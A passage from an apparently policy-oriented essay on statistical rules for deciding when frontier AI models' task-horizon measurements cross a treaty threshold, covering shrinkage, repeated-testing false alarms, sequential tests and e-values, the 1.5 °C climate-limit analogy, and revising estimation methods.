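and the pooled estimate is 8 × 2^0.42, or 10.7 hours. If T is 12 hours, the measurement alone implies a 73% chance that the model has crossed, and the pooled estimate implies 36%. Under the point-estimate rule, pooling reverses the ruling.

Statisticians call this shrinkage. It improves estimates on average, because a measurement far above the trend is usually partly luck. But the formula moves every measurement the same proportion of the way back to the trend on a logarithmic scale, and would turn a measured 64 hours into 19. If AI progress sometimes jumps, shrinkage makes the largest errors on the models that a threshold should catch.

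One remedy is to have the calculation allow for jumps above the trend. Suppose one model in five belongs to a group whose horizons are centred on twice the trend. The measurement of 16 hours then raises the chance that this model belongs to that group from 20% to 32%, and the chance that it has crossed 12 hours is 50%. That is a fairer summary, but it depends on the one-in-five assumption, and there have been too few frontier models to estimate that proportion well.

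These numbers resemble those for Claude Mythos Preview. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours in November 2025. At the growth rate of the preceding years, the frontier would have reached about eight hours by April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. METR measured Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. Given the spread around the trend and the measurement error, a twofold gap is only 1.1 standard deviations, so the horizon estimate alone wasn't enough to tell a jump from luck.

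Anthropic's version of the Epoch index suggested a real change but didn't establish what kind. Mythos Preview scored 5.8 points above a line through the company's earlier frontier models, which rose by 13.6 points a year, so it was about five months ahead of that trend. Opus 4.7, which Anthropic released days later, was only 1.0 point above the line. The estimated acceleration depended heavily on where Anthropic placed the bend in the line. Growth became 1.86 times as fast with the bend at Opus 4.5 and 4.28 times as fast with the bend at Opus 4.6.

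In November, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph of these scores in *dprkay's Shortform*, using several selections of models. METR had rejected the idea that there was only a jump. dprkay found that a jump at Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the old rate, also matched the data well. Without the Mythos models, the Opus models had a slope of 34.8 points a year, steeper than the Mythos line's 27 to 29. dprkay suspects that Anthropic was using Mythos to improve the smaller models, which would let them catch up for a while, but allows that the pattern could be noise because the error bars are very large.

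The later evidence favours a lasting change. dprkay places Opus 5.5 and one of Anthropic's unreleased models close to the Mythos line, which would be unlikely if Mythos Preview had scored well by chance. A body that had adjusted its estimate for Mythos Preview towards the old trend in April would have underestimated both that model and its successors. But a body that had accepted the 4.28-fold acceleration would have made a larger mistake. That acceleration implies roughly one doubling a month, which would have taken a 16-hour horizon to about 2,700 hours by 20 November.

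Formal tests for a change in slope need more data than a body would usually have. Epoch AI's analysis of whether AI capabilities have accelerated found a speed-up on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It found none on the WeirdML V2 benchmark, but with only about a year of earlier data there, it could easily have missed one.

The trend is probably safest to use for deciding how closely to examine a model. A result well above the trend line would lead to a second test on new tasks, and the ruling on that model would use only its own two results, without shrinking them toward the trend. The trend could still inform a ruling on whether the frontier has crossed the threshold, since that ruling concerns many models at once.

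### Ruling again and again

The lower-bound rule has a 2.5% chance of a false alarm for each model exactly at T, so the chance of at least one false alarm grows as the body applies the rule to more such models. If the models' errors are independent, that chance is 12% for five models and 40% for twenty. Shared error lowers it because the models tend to be wrong together. With an r of 0.7, the chance for five models is about 7%.

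The highest of several estimates is also likely to be too high. If five models are all at T and s is 0.354, the highest of the five estimates is about 1.5 times T on average, or 1.25 times T if r is 0.7. A body that uses the top-scoring model's result as its estimate of the frontier will therefore tend to declare a crossing early. Retesting that model on new tasks removes most of this bias, because the second result wasn't selected for being high.

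The simplest protection is to divide the permitted chance of a false alarm among the models. To keep the total at 2.5% over five models, the body can allow each one 0.5%. This raises k from 1.96 to 2.58 and the trigger for a T of 350 hours from 700 hours to about 870, which delays a declaration by roughly another month at the present pace. Researchers divide their permitted error similarly when they check a clinical trial several times before it ends.

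Unlike a trial, a series of AI releases has no planned end. A false-alarm budget can last forever if each test uses half of what remains, but by the tenth model the body would need an estimate of 4.2T to declare a crossing. That would be perverse, because later models are more likely to have crossed the threshold. A budget that renews every year avoids this problem, but the body must accept a fixed risk of a false alarm each year.

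#### Wald's test

The statistician Abraham Wald devised a test that can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. After each observation, the tester calculates how many times more probable the results so far would be under one hypothesis than under the other. Suppose the hypotheses are that a model's horizon is T or 2T, and the body accepts a 2.5% chance of error either way. It declares a crossing when the ratio reaches 39 to 1 in favour of 2T, clears the model when it reaches 39 to 1 in favour of T, and otherwise tests the model on another task.

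With a success curve as shallow as Opus 4.6's, a fixed-size suite would need about 260 unrelated tasks near the threshold to achieve these error rates. Wald's test would need about 120 on average if the true horizon were T or 2T, and about 230 if it were halfway between them on a logarithmic scale. The body would still have to prepare all the tasks beforehand, but any it didn't use would stay secret, so it could use them to test the next model.

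Wald's test assumes that the quantity being tested stays the same while evidence accumulates. This is true when evaluators give one model more tasks, but not when they combine results from successive models whose horizons keep growing.

#### Page's sum and e-values

In 1954, the British statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum for monitoring a production line that might go wrong at any moment. The inspector adds up the logarithms of the evidence ratios and resets the sum to zero whenever it falls below zero. Without the reset, early models far below T would build up so much evidence against a crossing that later models might take years to overcome it. A single model at 90 hours would count against a crossing by a factor of about 12,000.

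If T is 350 hours and s is 0.354, an estimate ĥ is (ĥ/495)^5.53 times as probable when the true horizon is 2T as when it is T. On a logarithmic scale, 495 hours is midway between T and 2T, so only estimates above it count towards a crossing. The table covers three models in turn.

| Estimate | Ratio for this model | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 600 h | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| 650 h | 4.5 | 13 |
| 680 h | 5.8 | 76 |

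None of the three would trigger the lower-bound rule, which requires 700 hours, but together they would pass a limit of 39. Page's method will eventually raise a false alarm if it runs long enough, so the user sets the limit to achieve an acceptable average time between false alarms.

An e-value is a non-negative measure of evidence that averages at most 1 when the hypothesis under test is true. The ratios in the table are e-values for the hypothesis that no model has crossed T, provided the errors are independent and s is right. If the body multiplies the e-values from successive models and never resets the product, then under that hypothesis the product has at most a 1 in 40 (2.5%) chance of ever reaching 40, however often the body checks it and whenever it stops. To avoid carrying evidence from much older models, the body would have to name in advance the first model to count.

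The product is evidence only about the frontier. In the table, 76 is strong evidence that at least one of the three models has crossed the threshold, but it doesn't identify which one. The calculation also assumes that the errors in the models' estimates are independent. If all the models were exactly at T and their estimates shared the same error, the chance of the product eventually reaching 40 could be as high as 16%. A body that tests each model on the same suite should therefore not multiply these ratios as if the results were independent. It would need separate private tasks for each round, or a formula that includes r.

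Researchers have already used such methods to monitor AI systems. In *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (2023), Chugg and colleagues use e-values to check a deployed system for unequal treatment of groups as data arrive. *An Auditing Test to Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter and colleagues, 2024) compares a language model's outputs with those of an earlier version and can detect a change from a few hundred examples while limiting false alarms. In both cases new outputs are easy to obtain, whereas a task-horizon evaluator has few long tasks. The methods would be easiest to apply to repeated tests of one model.

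### Waiting for certainty: the 1.5 °C limit

Governments face a similar problem over global warming. The 2015 Paris Agreement commits its parties to pursue efforts to limit warming to 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels, but it doesn't specify how to determine when the world has passed that level. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) uses the average over 20 years and dates the crossing to the middle of the period. Observations can therefore confirm a crossing only about ten years after it happens, by which time the world will have warmed by roughly another quarter of a degree.

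The World Meteorological Organization estimated that 2024 was about 1.55 °C warmer than pre-industrial levels, making it the first calendar year above the 1.5 °C limit. It estimated long-term warming at only 1.34 to 1.41 °C, because El Niño, a natural warm phase in the Pacific, had helped raise that year's temperature. In 2025 the temperature fell to about 1.44 °C, so a rule requiring two consecutive years above the limit would not have declared a crossing.

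In *Approaching 1.5 °C* (2023), Betts and colleagues proposed avoiding the ten-year wait by averaging the last ten years of observations with projections for the next ten. The result describes the present, but half of it is a forecast, so a country that disliked the answer could dispute the climate models.

Two 2025 studies in *Nature Climate Change* looked instead at what a single warm year or a run of warm months indicates about long-term warming. Bevacqua, Schleussner and Zscheischler found that, for lower levels of warming the world has already passed, the first year above each level fell within the 20-year period whose average reached it. One year above 1.5 °C therefore suggests that the long-term crossing is at most about a decade away, unless emissions fall very fast. Cannon found that in climate simulations, twelve consecutive months above 1.5 °C usually came after the long-term average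 had crossed that level. Cannon's conclusion is stronger, but it holds for the real climate only if the simulations reproduce natural variability correctly.

Averaging over a long period works better for temperatures than for horizons. A typical year departs from the warming trend by about a tenth of a degree, or about as much as the planet warms in four years at the present rate. With an s of 0.354 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, a typical error in a horizon equals less than two months of growth. If a body averaged a year of models and waited for the average to cross T, it would declare the crossing about six months late, when the frontier was at 3.2T. Errors shared across the models would also limit how much averaging improved accuracy.

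Evaluators could easily apply Bevacqua and colleagues' method to horizons that AI has already passed, such as 15 minutes, one hour and four hours, by checking how often later estimates also exceeded each horizon after the first one did. This check would show how much to trust a single result under the chosen rule. It wouldn't expose errors common to the whole suite, because later models' results would share those errors and seem to confirm the first.

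### When the estimator changes

A change in method can move a threshold crossing even when the thing being measured has not changed. In its 2021 report, the IPCC attributed about 0.1 °C (about four years of warming) of the increase in its estimate of past warming to better methods and new data. Such revisions would be more frequent under a horizon agreement, and they could change the trend as well as the levels. METR noted that the March 2026 correction affected recent models more than earlier ones. If a 20% cut applied to the newest model's horizon but not to that of a model released a year earlier, an estimated doubling time of 4 months would become about 4.5.

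Under the international accounting standard IAS 8, a company restates past accounts if it finds a material error in them, but applies an improved estimate only from then on. A ruling body could likewise recalculate every past ruling when somebody proves a mistake in the software or data, but apply a better curve or new human times only to models it hasn't yet ruled on. Corrections must be able to change rulings in both directions, so if one raises a cleared model above the trigger, the body should declare the crossing, perhaps after a short period in which the developer can check the calculation. The body would need the result of every individual run to recalculate its rulings, so the treaty should require evaluators to keep these results.

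Unlimited recalculation would bring back the problem of repeated tests, because each new method gives somebody another chance to get the ruling they want. The body could adopt improved methods on one fixed date a year. It could choose them by how well they predict results on tasks left out of the fit, before anyone calculates how they would affect a pending case.

When the task suite changes, the body should fit each trend within one suite, because joining results from two suites can distort the growth rate. If it joins Mythos Preview's 16 hours on the old suite in April 2026 to a frontier of 40 hours on the new suite in November, it gets a doubling time of about 5.6 months, compared with 3.6 months on the new suite alone. The 16 hours was only a minimum, so the true growth across the join would be slower still. Converting T to the new suite also adds error. If five models that took both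 suites gave conversion factors with a log spread of 0.3, the average factor would be uncertain by about 30% each way, and that error would apply to every later ruling on the new suite.
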